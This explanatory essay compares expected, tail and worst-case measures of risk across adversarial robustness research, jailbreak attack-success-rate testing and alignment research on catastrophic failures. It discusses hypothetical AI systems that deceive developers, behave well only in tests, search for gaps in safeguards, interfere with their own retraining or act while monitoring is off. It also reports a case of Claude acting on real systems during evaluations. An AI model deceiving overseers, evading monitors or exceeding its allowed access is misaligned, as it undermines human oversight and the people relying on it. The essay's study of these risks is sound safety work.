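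*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless traces its version of adversarial risk back to Wald. The connection holds if Nature's set of distributions is wide enough. In the example, the set would have to include the distribution in which input 1 always has change A and input 2 always has change B. The largest expected loss over the set is then 1, the same as the adversarial risk.

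Adversarial risk also assumes that the developer commits to a model first and the attacker then responds to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that an attacker who commits to a procedure before seeing the model has in effect chosen a fixed distribution of inputs. The developer can collect samples from that distribution and train on them.

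### From altered images to adversarial training

Research on adversarial risk grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for small changes that would make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were barely visible. When random noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes about 16 times smaller, found by searching, reduced its accuracy to zero.

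Szegedy and colleagues described the failures as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Different networks shared some of these failures. When the researchers took digits altered to fool one network and gave them to another, the second network misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair.

At first, training on altered images seemed to improve accuracy on unaltered ones. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network this way, and it misread fewer than 1.2% of unaltered digits, compared with about 1.3% for the best alternative they mention. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster way to produce altered images, and training on them also reduced the error on unaltered digits.

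Mądry and colleagues made adversarial risk itself the training objective:

smallest value, over all models h, of E[ largest value of L(h(x′), Y) over all x′ in N(X) ]

The opponent solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimization outside them. In adversarial training, a program alters each training image to raise the loss, and the developer adjusts the model to lower the loss on the altered images. If the adversarial risk reached zero, no allowed change could fool the model, however the opponent searched for one.

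"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under the strongest attack tested. Results on handwritten digits were better, at 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under attack, even though the allowed changes were much larger. Small networks trained this way failed to learn the task and gave every image the same answer.

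On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 model in April 2026 had an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% on images altered by an opponent. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, still lists it first. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model dates from 2023 and scores 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% on altered ones. Progress at the top so far seems to have slowed, and the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on at least a quarter of images when an opponent may alter them.

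### Weak attacks and false security

The words "at least" are necessary because testers usually can't calculate the largest loss over an allowed set. Instead, they run an attack, a program that searches the set for a failure, and report the average loss it causes. The attack can miss failures, but every failure it finds is real. If the detector in the earlier example has an adversarial risk of 0.30 and the attack finds a failure for only 100 of the 1,000 photographs, the tester will report 0.10.

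A weak attack misses failures, so it makes adversarial risk look lower than it is, and testing on more photographs doesn't correct this error. In an ordinary test, by contrast, the average loss on a random sample doesn't tend to be too high or too low, and it becomes more accurate as the sample grows. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true adversarial risk and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to the attack. Because the measured risk is only a surrogate for the true one, a developer can improve it either by removing failures or by making them harder for the attack to find.

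Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences with a stronger search. Their table of accuracy on altered images includes these results, with ImageNet as a large collection of photographs:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | below 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | below 47% |
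| Randomness in the model | ImageNet | 36% | below 1% |
| High-level Guided Denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

PixelDefend looked much safer than adversarial training in the earlier figures. The stronger attack removed most of its protection, but no large drop was reported for adversarial training.

Such failures were common. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that three papers had shown to be weaker than their developers reported. They suggest checking whether a model appears to do better against an opponent with more information or fewer restrictions. If it does, the test is incomplete, because the stronger opponent can always copy the weaker one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that other researchers quickly found most proposed defences to be incorrect, and gave advice on testing defences.

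Standardized attacks have made large errors less likely but have not eliminated them. MeanSparse, a modification of the leading CIFAR-10 model, scored 75.28% under RobustBench's standard attack, which would have put it first. A stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. On CIFAR-100, the same modification's score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. These corrections are two to three points, compared with 65 or more for some defences in the table.

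A guarantee requires an upper limit on adversarial risk, which no attack can provide. Uesato and colleagues mention methods that replace the opponent's problem with an easier one that a computer can solve exactly. If the easier problem allows everything the opponent could do and more, its answer is at least as large as the true maximum loss. This limit is certain, but it may be too high to be useful, and it applies only to the changes included in the calculation.

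### How an opponent changes what counts as harm

Statistical risk weights each failure by how often its input occurs, but adversarial risk ignores frequency within the set of inputs an opponent is allowed to choose from. If an opponent can alter a photograph in one allowed way that makes the model fail, that photograph counts as a complete failure, even if a million other versions of it are safe.

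Systems A and B from the first section have the same statistical risk, 0.01, but different adversarial risks. If an opponent can replace any request with any other of the million, the adversarial risk is the loss from the system's worst error, which is 1 for system A and 9,001 for system B. In ordinary use, at 1,000 requests a day, system B would have a severe failure about once every three years. An opponent who knows the failing request can cause one with every request they send.

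System B's CVaR at 0.1% was only 10, but adversarial risk counts the severe error in full for every request from which the opponent can reach it. Tighter limits on the opponent reduce the error's effect. If the opponent can reach the failing request from only 100 of the million requests, those 100 contribute 100 × 9,001 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.9, to the adversarial risk.

Adversarial risk still depends on how often each original input occurs, because the expectation outside the maximum averages over those inputs. If an opponent can make a speech recognizer fail on every request from a minority who make 5% of requests, but on no others, the adversarial risk is only 0.05.

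Adversarial risk assumes that an opponent alters every input in the worst allowed way, so it does not measure how probable an attack is. A CIFAR-10 model with an adversarial risk of 0.26 would misclassify 26% of the photographs it receives only if somebody attacked them all. To estimate safety risk from adversarial risk, an analyst also has to estimate how many people would attack, how often they would succeed within their time and budget, and how much damage each success would cause.

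### Whether the allowed set matches a real threat

Gilmer and colleagues object that small changes to images correspond to few real attacks. They found well over fifty papers that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image, may change it only by a small mathematical distance, and succeeds if the classifier makes a mistake. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that nobody could see, and found no compelling example.

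Real attackers usually aren't limited to tiny changes. A spammer writes a message from scratch, and it only has to carry an advertisement. A person who illegally streams a boxing match can visibly alter the picture because viewers will tolerate it. A common example is a stop sign that a self-driving car must recognize. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking the sign over is easier than altering it subtly, and works every time. The car has to cope with fallen signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a detector that fails less often under tiny changes is better if it misses more ordinary signs.

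The usual measures of distance are also poor guides to what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change. Two images can be at the same distance from an original even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks obviously damaged.

Researchers who use these rules can defend them as a first step. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that better measures of visual similarity are needed, and Uesato and colleagues consider protection against small changes a necessary part of the larger problem. Adversarial risk over a wider set of changes that includes all the small ones is at least as high as the risk over the small ones alone, so a high risk under small changes implies a high risk under any threat that includes them. The risk from the spammer or the fallen sign can still be high when the risk under small changes is low.

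The objection is therefore strong against claims that a model is secure, but weaker against using small changes to study how a model works. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for such studies outside security. One comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, in which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that robust models tend to learn features that match human perception better than those of ordinary models.

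### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The same paper argues that robustness and ordinary accuracy may conflict, and proves that they do in a simple setting. For example, suppose a model can use one clear feature, such as an object's shape, which gives the right answer 90% of the time and which the opponent can't change. Or it can combine many faint features, which together give the right answer 99% of the time but which the opponent can reverse. Using the faint features gives 99% accuracy on unaltered images and 1% on altered ones, while using the clear feature gives 90% on both. Using the faint features therefore minimizes statistical risk, but using the clear feature minimizes adversarial risk, and more data would not remove this conflict.

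*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and the allowed changes. For the 90 models with an exact design match, the averages ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The largest accuracy gain over a matched model was 0.4 points. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracy from published results, so differences in training also affect the comparison. Some of the adversarially trained models had extra training images, which may make the accuracy gap look smaller than it is.

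Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how common attacks are. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 in which ordinary training gave an accuracy of 94.38% on unaltered images and 1.25% under attack. Adversarial training gave 84.38% on unaltered images and 47.07% under attack. If all errors are equally serious, adversarial training is better only when opponents attack more than about 18% of the images. If an error on an attacked image is 100 times as serious as any other, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. Such a weighting may be realistic for a bank or a malware filter, because attackers choose the cases where an error benefits them.

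Many researchers look for a better balance between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy on altered ones. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods by the mean of the two. This mean is the expected accuracy if opponents attack half of all images, so using it assumes an attack rate that few systems would face.

Robey and colleagues propose a measure between the average and the maximum. They count an input as a failure only if the model is wrong on more than a fraction ρ of the allowed changes, drawn at random. If ρ is 1%, an image that the model gets wrong under 0.5% of the changes counts as safe. Their training method applies CVaR to the possible changes to each image instead of to different images. They argue that adversarial training gives too much weight to a few rare changes, and prove that in a simple problem with many dimensions, tolerating any fixed positive fraction of failures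 removes almost all of the drop in accuracy.

Their results on CIFAR-10 show what this protects against:

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images with at least 99% of random changes classified correctly | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

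The method is the best of the three against random disturbances and loses little accuracy on unaltered images, which makes it attractive for a camera with a noisy sensor. It is no better than ordinary training against an opponent, because an opponent looks for the few failing changes that the method tolerates. Robey and colleagues show that accuracy under attack rises as ρ shrinks, but accuracy on unaltered images then falls.

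### Attack success rates for language models

For language models, testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of a collection of attacks that makes the model fail. In practice, the collection consists of forbidden requests, which the attacks rephrase or repeat, and a person or another language model judges whether each response counts as a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find the name misleading because the rate is normally the share of requests for which the attacker reached the goal, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

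Papers differ in how many attempts they allow. In one comparison on the model Llama 2 13B, a new method scored 89% with 392 responses to choose from for each request, while an older one scored 31% with a single response. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response among 392 is 98%. The figures therefore don't show that the new method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 undisguised requests to a smaller version of the model. Under one setting, with 50 responses to each request, 83% of the requests had at least one response that counted as a success.

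Much of the disagreement comes from whether people take the maximum over attacks before or after the expectation over requests. Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks on each of 100 requests, and each attack succeeds on five requests that no other attack succeeds on. The tester could report a success rate of either 5% or 100% from these 2,000 results. The average success rate over all the results is 5%, and so is the success rate of the best single attack. But every request has an attack that succeeds on it, so an attacker who can try all 20 on each request has a success rate of 100%.

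Even the 100% figure is a maximum over only 20 attacks. If the judge is right, the collection gives a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve against those requests, as do the image attacks that Uesato and colleagues studied for their inputs. If all 20 attacks had failed, the measured rate would have been zero, but the true adversarial risk over a wider set of attacks could still have been close to 1.

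Judges do make mistakes, which can push the measured rate in either direction. If α is the true success rate for one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

(share of successes the judge detects) × α + (share of failures the judge wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. For the system with the higher measured rate, the judge detects 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes. A tester who relied on the measured rates would wrongly conclude that one system was safer.

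The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that testers had based on AI companies' usage policies. One asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of danger. The rate also usually counts every success as 1, whether the response contains a rude joke or instructions for a weapon.

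An attack success rate also differs from the probability of failure in use, because testers choose the requests and attacks, and users send them in different proportions. Suppose 5% of attacks on a model succeed in testing, and one in 10,000 requests from its users is an attack like those in the test. Successful attacks then make up about five in a million requests. If attackers try again after each failure, or share the attacks that work, that proportion can be much higher with no change in the model. To estimate it, a company needs records of how people attack the system, and those records will become outdated as attackers learn which requests succeed.

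## Worst-case criteria in alignment research

Adversarial risk takes a maximum over the changes an opponent may make to each input, but then averages over the inputs. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, often reject even that average for the most severe failures. They worry that a system could do something irreversible, such as disabling the controls its developers would use to correct it. Good performance at other times would not make up for such a failure, and the developers might be unable to retrain the system afterwards.

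Good average performance is also weak evidence that no such failure will happen. The failure may be too rare to appear in training, or it may depend on conditions that arise only in use. A capable system might also behave well during tests but differently later. Even if each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous mistake, an agent that takes 10 million actions will almost certainly make at least one.

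### Separating catastrophe from reward

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen "even a single time". His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a record of the agent's observations and actions. During training, a judge can examine any record, real or invented, and decide whether it is catastrophic. Once deployed, the agent has no time to consult the judge. Christiano measures performance by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs.

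An expected reward would combine ordinary performance and the risk of catastrophe in one number. Suppose agent 1 earns 0.95 per episode and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, while agent 2 earns 0.90 and has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If a catastrophe counts as a reward of −40, agent 1 has the higher expected reward, but if it counts as −60, agent 2 does. Christiano avoids choosing a value for a catastrophe by assuming that some policies never lead to one and aiming to do as well as the best of them. The parachute buyer in the section on Wald also set a limit before comparing costs, but that limit allowed 5% of bad lots through, while Christiano's target is zero catastrophes.

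With unlimited computing power, a developer could reach this target by simulating the agent in every possible environment before each episode. Whenever the judge found a catastrophic record, the developer would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. Christiano notes that this process must end if the agent is a competent learner. The difficulty is the size of the search, since even 100 yes-or-no observations can form about 10³⁰ different sequences.

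Christiano therefore suggested replacing the full search with a second AI system that tries to produce catastrophes, a form of adversarial training. The agent goes on to a real episode only after the second system has failed a set number of times in a row. He saw serious problems with the approach and did not expect it to work on its own.

In 2018 he called the difficulty of optimizing worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons why it might be impossible to align systems built with existing methods. However hard developers search, they may miss failures that occur in use. If the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, developers would find about 24 failures in a year and only about ten more in a thousand years.

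Christiano considered two other approaches, verification and transparency. Verification means proving that no input makes a system misbehave, but it requires a precise description of misbehaviour, which nobody has for human values in general. Transparency means inspecting a model's internals. He was more hopeful about this for failures in which a model uses its intelligence to do harm. Training shapes only the parts of a model that do something on the training data, so the abilities behind such a failure should be active on that data, and researchers can look for them there.

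### When average performance is enough

Average performance can suffice if mistakes are small and developers can correct them in time. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. The system may perform badly when its inputs change, but its developers keep training it on the new cases, and it improves before anything irreversible happens, so the developers don't need to anticipate every difficult case.

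Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. The largest difference that a single decision can make to the outcome is ρ. The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can train it on the results of an earlier one. T is the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than a constant multiple of

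ρ × k × √T

If the constant is 1, a single decision can lose at most 1 unit, and the delay is ten decisions, then the bound over 10,000 decisions is 1,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is 10,000 units, or 0.01 per decision. The average shortfall shrinks because the system keeps learning. But if a single decision could lose a million units, the bound over a million decisions would be 10 billion units, or 10,000 per decision, which would be useless if ordinary decisions were worth about 1 unit each.

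A setting is "low-stakes" only if ρk, which is roughly the damage a system can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. A translation service can probably meet this condition, because its developer can collect complaints for a month and lose little. An agent that controls a bank's payments may not, since it could empty many accounts in an hour. The condition also fails if an AI system can interfere with its own retraining, because the delay may then have no limit.

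The mathematical guarantee holds only for convex losses, which have no poor local minima where training can get stuck. Neural networks do not meet this condition, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them. His argument also assumes that the training objective correctly measures how each decision affects the outcome. If people cannot recognize a bad decision, retraining will not correct it, however small it is. Christiano acknowledges that a low-stakes world could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. Low stakes make rare failures less important, but researchers still have to choose a good loss function.

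### Four kinds of worst case

Researchers use worst-case criteria when the stakes are high, but "worst case" has at least four meanings, each a maximum over a different set. The table applies each meaning to an agent that maintains a company's servers.

| Worst case over | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything the model could receive | One unusual request makes the agent delete every backup |
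| Deployment conditions | The mix of tasks, the available tools and the surrounding safeguards | The agent makes a common mistake while the monitoring system is down |
| Hypotheses about the model's aims | The plausible accounts of what the model learned in training | The agent has learned to hide its mistakes from the company |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and further training that could draw out the model's abilities | With better software, the agent could break into other companies' servers |

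The worst case over inputs is the largest loss on any single input. The worst case over deployment conditions can instead be the largest expected loss under any one condition. For example, a developer might calculate the agent's expected loss with monitoring on and with monitoring off, and take the larger figure. This is distributional robustness, where each condition corresponds to one distribution in the set.

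The worst case over hypotheses considers the different kinds of model a developer might have. In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. He looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with such an AI. The hypotheses are stories about what neural networks learn, and a method fails if even one plausible story ends badly. A researcher can use this criterion without believing the worst story. Cryptographers similarly assume that a spy reads every message, because a code that is safe under that assumption is also safe when nobody is reading them.

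The worst hypothesis may be unlikely. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the models that training could produce would deceive their developers. If training doesn't favour these models, the chance of getting one is 1 in 1,000. But a deceptive model may search for weaknesses in the developers' safeguards. Whether it can find an action that gets past them then matters much more than what proportion of its possible actions would.

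Elicitation differs from the other three because it measures the most a model can do, not the largest loss. A model that can write a working cyberattack when given the right tools may never do so in use. Worst-case elicitation therefore gives an upper limit on a model's abilities, and an analyst still has to ask who would use them and for what.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the server agent handles every request correctly with monitoring on, it passes a test over all inputs in that condition, but that test does not cover its behaviour with monitoring off. Readers therefore learn little from a claim about "the worst case" unless it specifies the set of cases considered.

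### An early attempt to eliminate failures

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran a small experiment aimed at the worst case over inputs. They wanted to avoid even one catastrophic failure in use while keeping good average performance. A language model had to continue stories without introducing any new injury to a character. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each proposed sentence was injurious. They defined a "catastrophe" as an injurious sentence that the classifier let through.

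The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier wrongly accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate.

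The final classifiers rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%. They also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories. People who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, counting ties as half.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
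|---|---|---|
| Injurious passages missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The ordinary test used 100,033 randomly drawn passages, but it may have been too small to show even a large improvement, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with any miss rate from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340. Finding a failure took twice as long, which would matter against an impatient attacker. On a strict worst-case criterion, however, the classifier was no better, because people could still find failures.

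The team later judged that its first announcement had been too positive. In a follow-up, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of contractors' rewrites, most of which were injurious. The researchers suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognizing telltale signs of the attacks in its training data.

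They did not consider this strong evidence against adversarial training. Their classifier was small, they had updated it too rarely, and the contractors had mostly supplied borderline injuries. They also thought the task was a poor model of the danger. The classifier could fail simply by not understanding an injury, but they were most worried about harms that only a highly capable system could cause. A system skilled enough to cause such a catastrophe might easily avoid causing one if its training gave it the right incentives.

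### From a cost to a forbidden event

This work separates catastrophes from all other outcomes instead of adding up losses of different sizes. Suppose that any loss above 1,000 counts as a catastrophe. System A from the first section then has no catastrophes in its million requests, and system B has one. System B therefore fails under Christiano's rule that a single catastrophe means failure, even though the two systems have the same expected loss.

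The size of a catastrophe does not matter once it passes the cut-off. System B would also fail if its worst loss were 9 million instead of 9,001, or if it had 50 such losses. Wald's simplified loss also replaced everything above a cut-off with 1, but he still calculated the probability of a wrong decision. A worst-case criterion leaves out the probability too and depends only on whether the event can happen.

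The cut-off is therefore very important, since system B would pass with a cut-off of 10,000. Losses below the cut-off also don't count towards the criterion, including all 10,000 of system A's errors. Christiano's second number, the reward, can account for them, but only when comparing agents that have already passed.

### Two recent statements of the argument

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) defines safety by the worst case, so a system is safe only if it is proven not to cause catastrophic harm on any possible input. He argues that average performance gives little assurance of safety for highly capable systems, because a system with the wrong aims would search for the rare cases in which it could do harm, and a more capable one would be better at finding them.

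His argument begins with a graded criterion that safety engineers use, the F–N curve. It limits the frequency F of accidents that kill N people:

F × N^α ≤ k

If k is 0.01 and α is 1, accidents that kill ten people may happen at most once in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill 1,000 people at most once in 100,000 years. A larger α makes the limit fall faster as the number of deaths grows. Yao reasons that more capable systems can do more damage, so the acceptable error rate approaches zero.

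However, the curve's limit on probability stays above zero for any finite number of deaths. It therefore supports very strict limits for very capable systems, but not a requirement that no input ever cause a catastrophe.

Yao's claim that safe systems are almost impossible to find is weaker still. He argues that the safe settings of a neural network's weights have zero volume among all possible settings, so training would almost never reach them. But his proof sketch is about the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, which can have zero volume even if the safe region does not, just as a circle's edge has no area but the disc inside it does. In his own experiment with 50,000 random linear policies, about 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Such policies were rare, but random sampling would almost certainly have found none if they had zero volume.

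He also argues that checking safety is computationally intractable, meaning roughly that no known method can check every possible policy in a reasonable time. This is another worst-case claim, this time over policies, so it doesn't rule out that developers could build a particular system that is easy to check.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment researchers have to show what a system "cannot be made to do" and limit worst-case outcomes, while most AI researchers show what a system can do on average. When a system succeeds on 99.9% of a test, he considers the 0.1% it fails more informative.

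Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited. He also rejects a numerical target such as aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because alignment researchers lack the records of past failures and the well-defined failure modes that aviation engineers have. He proposes instead that researchers provide stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse, and let independent reviewers check it. Four of the ten alignment papers in his pilot review reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none of the ten cited independent verification. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone.

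### Testing for possibility

Companies have adopted a similar approach in their safety frameworks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for increasingly capable models.

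According to the Free Press Journal article *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. Neither condition mentions the probability of an attack or the expected damage.

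OpenAI acted before establishing that Astra had these abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it expanded its safety testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access". That qualification shows that the test is a worst case over ways of eliciting the model's abilities.

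A calculation of expected loss could have led to a different decision. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 2% chance that someone would misuse the ability if it exists, and that misuse would cause €10 billion of damage. The expected loss from misuse is €10 million. If a pause would prevent all of this damage but cost €20 million, a company that minimizes expected loss would continue, while one that acts whenever it cannot rule the ability out would pause.

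A practical advantage of the possibility test is that the company needs evidence only about the model's abilities, which it can test, and not about the intentions of future attackers. The test also places the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But "cannot rule out" can't mean that any probability above zero is enough, because no finite test reduces the probability to zero. OpenAI acted after strong evaluation results, so it must have used some standard of evidence, even if it didn't state one as a number.

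Reaching the threshold required OpenAI to strengthen safeguards during development and before release, but not to abandon the model. The aim is to prevent a serious attack, and the capability is a warning that the model could make one possible.

### Why the set needs a limit

A worst-case criterion that literally covers everything that could happen rules out every system. Even a pocket calculator could contribute to a disaster if somebody had connected a bomb to its display. If every system has the same largest loss, the criterion doesn't distinguish between them.

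*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) raises this objection to alignment research. In complex systems, a small change in conditions can lead to a catastrophe, so an unlimited definition would make all technology "non-safe". The paper proposes counting only "strategic" catastrophes as unsafe and treating others, called "agnostic", as safe. This narrows the definition but excludes too much. Guide 51 would count a pedestrian's death as harm whether the car pursued a harmful strategy or misread a shadow.

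Christiano limits the set differently in *Learning with catastrophes*. The judge should call a record catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to handle them. A reader of the post pointed out that if the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at the outcome, some environment produces a catastrophe whatever the agent does. So either the environment must have limits, or the judge must assess the agent's actions as well as their results.

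Another option is to accept a chance of catastrophe below some threshold, rather than try to rule it out entirely. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan of this kind from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano was a researcher in 2021. Developers would estimate the frequency of catastrophic behaviour and continue training until the estimate is acceptably small.

The floor has to reflect how often people will use the system. If a system makes a billion decisions and its developers want at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe, the chance per decision can be no more than about one in 100 billion. By the rule in the section on tail measures, ordinary testing would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

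The floor should also apply to the total probability of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe could happen in 1,000 independent ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. An analyst who ignored every possibility less likely than 1 in 1,000 would ignore all of them, although the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10%.

### The case for expected value

A defender of expected loss can reply that worst-case criteria are unnecessary, because a severe catastrophe should be assigned a very large loss, which the average will then reflect. A loss of a billion with a probability of one in a million adds 1,000 to the expected loss, far more than the 0.01 from systems A and B. Christiano himself described the danger from AI in these terms in an interview with Filan (2021), where he spoke of a future that might be 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

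Expected loss also avoids some unreasonable choices. A strict worst-case criterion would rule out a system with a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe, even if the system prevented thousands of deaths every year. Under the same criterion, reducing the chance of catastrophe from one in ten to one in a million would count as no improvement, since the catastrophe would still be possible.

Alignment researchers can answer that the average is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If the probability of the billion-unit loss is one in a trillion instead of one in a million, its contribution falls from 1,000 to 0.001. A test of 100,000 cases would probably show no failures with either probability, so it could hardly distinguish between them. For a catastrophe that has never happened, and that may depend on how a future system behaves, there may be no relevant frequency to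 measure, so the expected loss may depend almost entirely on a guess.

Worst-case criteria still involve guesswork, because someone has to decide which events are plausible enough to include, but that decision can require less precision than calculating an expected loss. An analyst who thinks the probability of a catastrophe is between one in a trillion and one in a million can include it without choosing a figure in between. But a small change of opinion near the threshold for plausibility can reverse the decision.

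An analyst can combine the two approaches by calculating the expected loss using the highest probability in the range. In this example, the catastrophe would contribute 1,000 to the expected loss. This is distributional robustness again, and it still lets the developer compare the danger with the system's benefits. The result depends on the upper end of the range, so the analyst most needs to justify that figure.

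Assigning a very large loss to catastrophes has a further weakness in training, because a catastrophe too rare to appear in the training sample has no effect on the empirical risk, however large its loss. Christiano's procedure gives each catastrophe a reward of only −1, but the developer keeps searching for catastrophes until no more turn up.

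## Where safety writing mixes the two meanings

Writers on AI safety use the word "risk" for expected losses, tail averages and worst cases, as well as for the probability and severity of harm. Three questions help a reader work out what a particular claim means:

1. What does the loss measure?
2. Over which distribution of cases?
3. Is the result an average, a tail or a maximum?

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot has "a safety risk of only 0.2%" because it answered ten of the 5,000 forbidden requests the company sent it. This figure is the average loss when an answer counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0, and the distribution is the company's list of requests. If 1 in 10,000 real requests is like those on the list, the chatbot gives a forbidden answer about once in every 5 million requests. To estimate the safety risk, an analyst would still need to know how often an answer leads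 to harm and how severe the harm is. The average would be the same whether or not one of the ten answers contained working instructions for a nerve agent.

### Low failure rates and low risk

A common mistake is to treat a low average failure rate as a low safety risk. Figures from a review by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could easily be misread this way. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Claude had acted on real systems after being told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

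Four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts is fewer than one in 2 million. But all four happened in evaluations built by one partner, where a set-up mistake had connected the model to the open internet. To estimate how often Claude behaves this way in that situation, we need to know how many evaluations had the same mistake. If there were 400, the rate would be 1%. Most of the other transcripts contain little evidence either way. The statement that no other case was as severe is about maximum severity, and it is only as reliable as the model that reviewed the transcripts.

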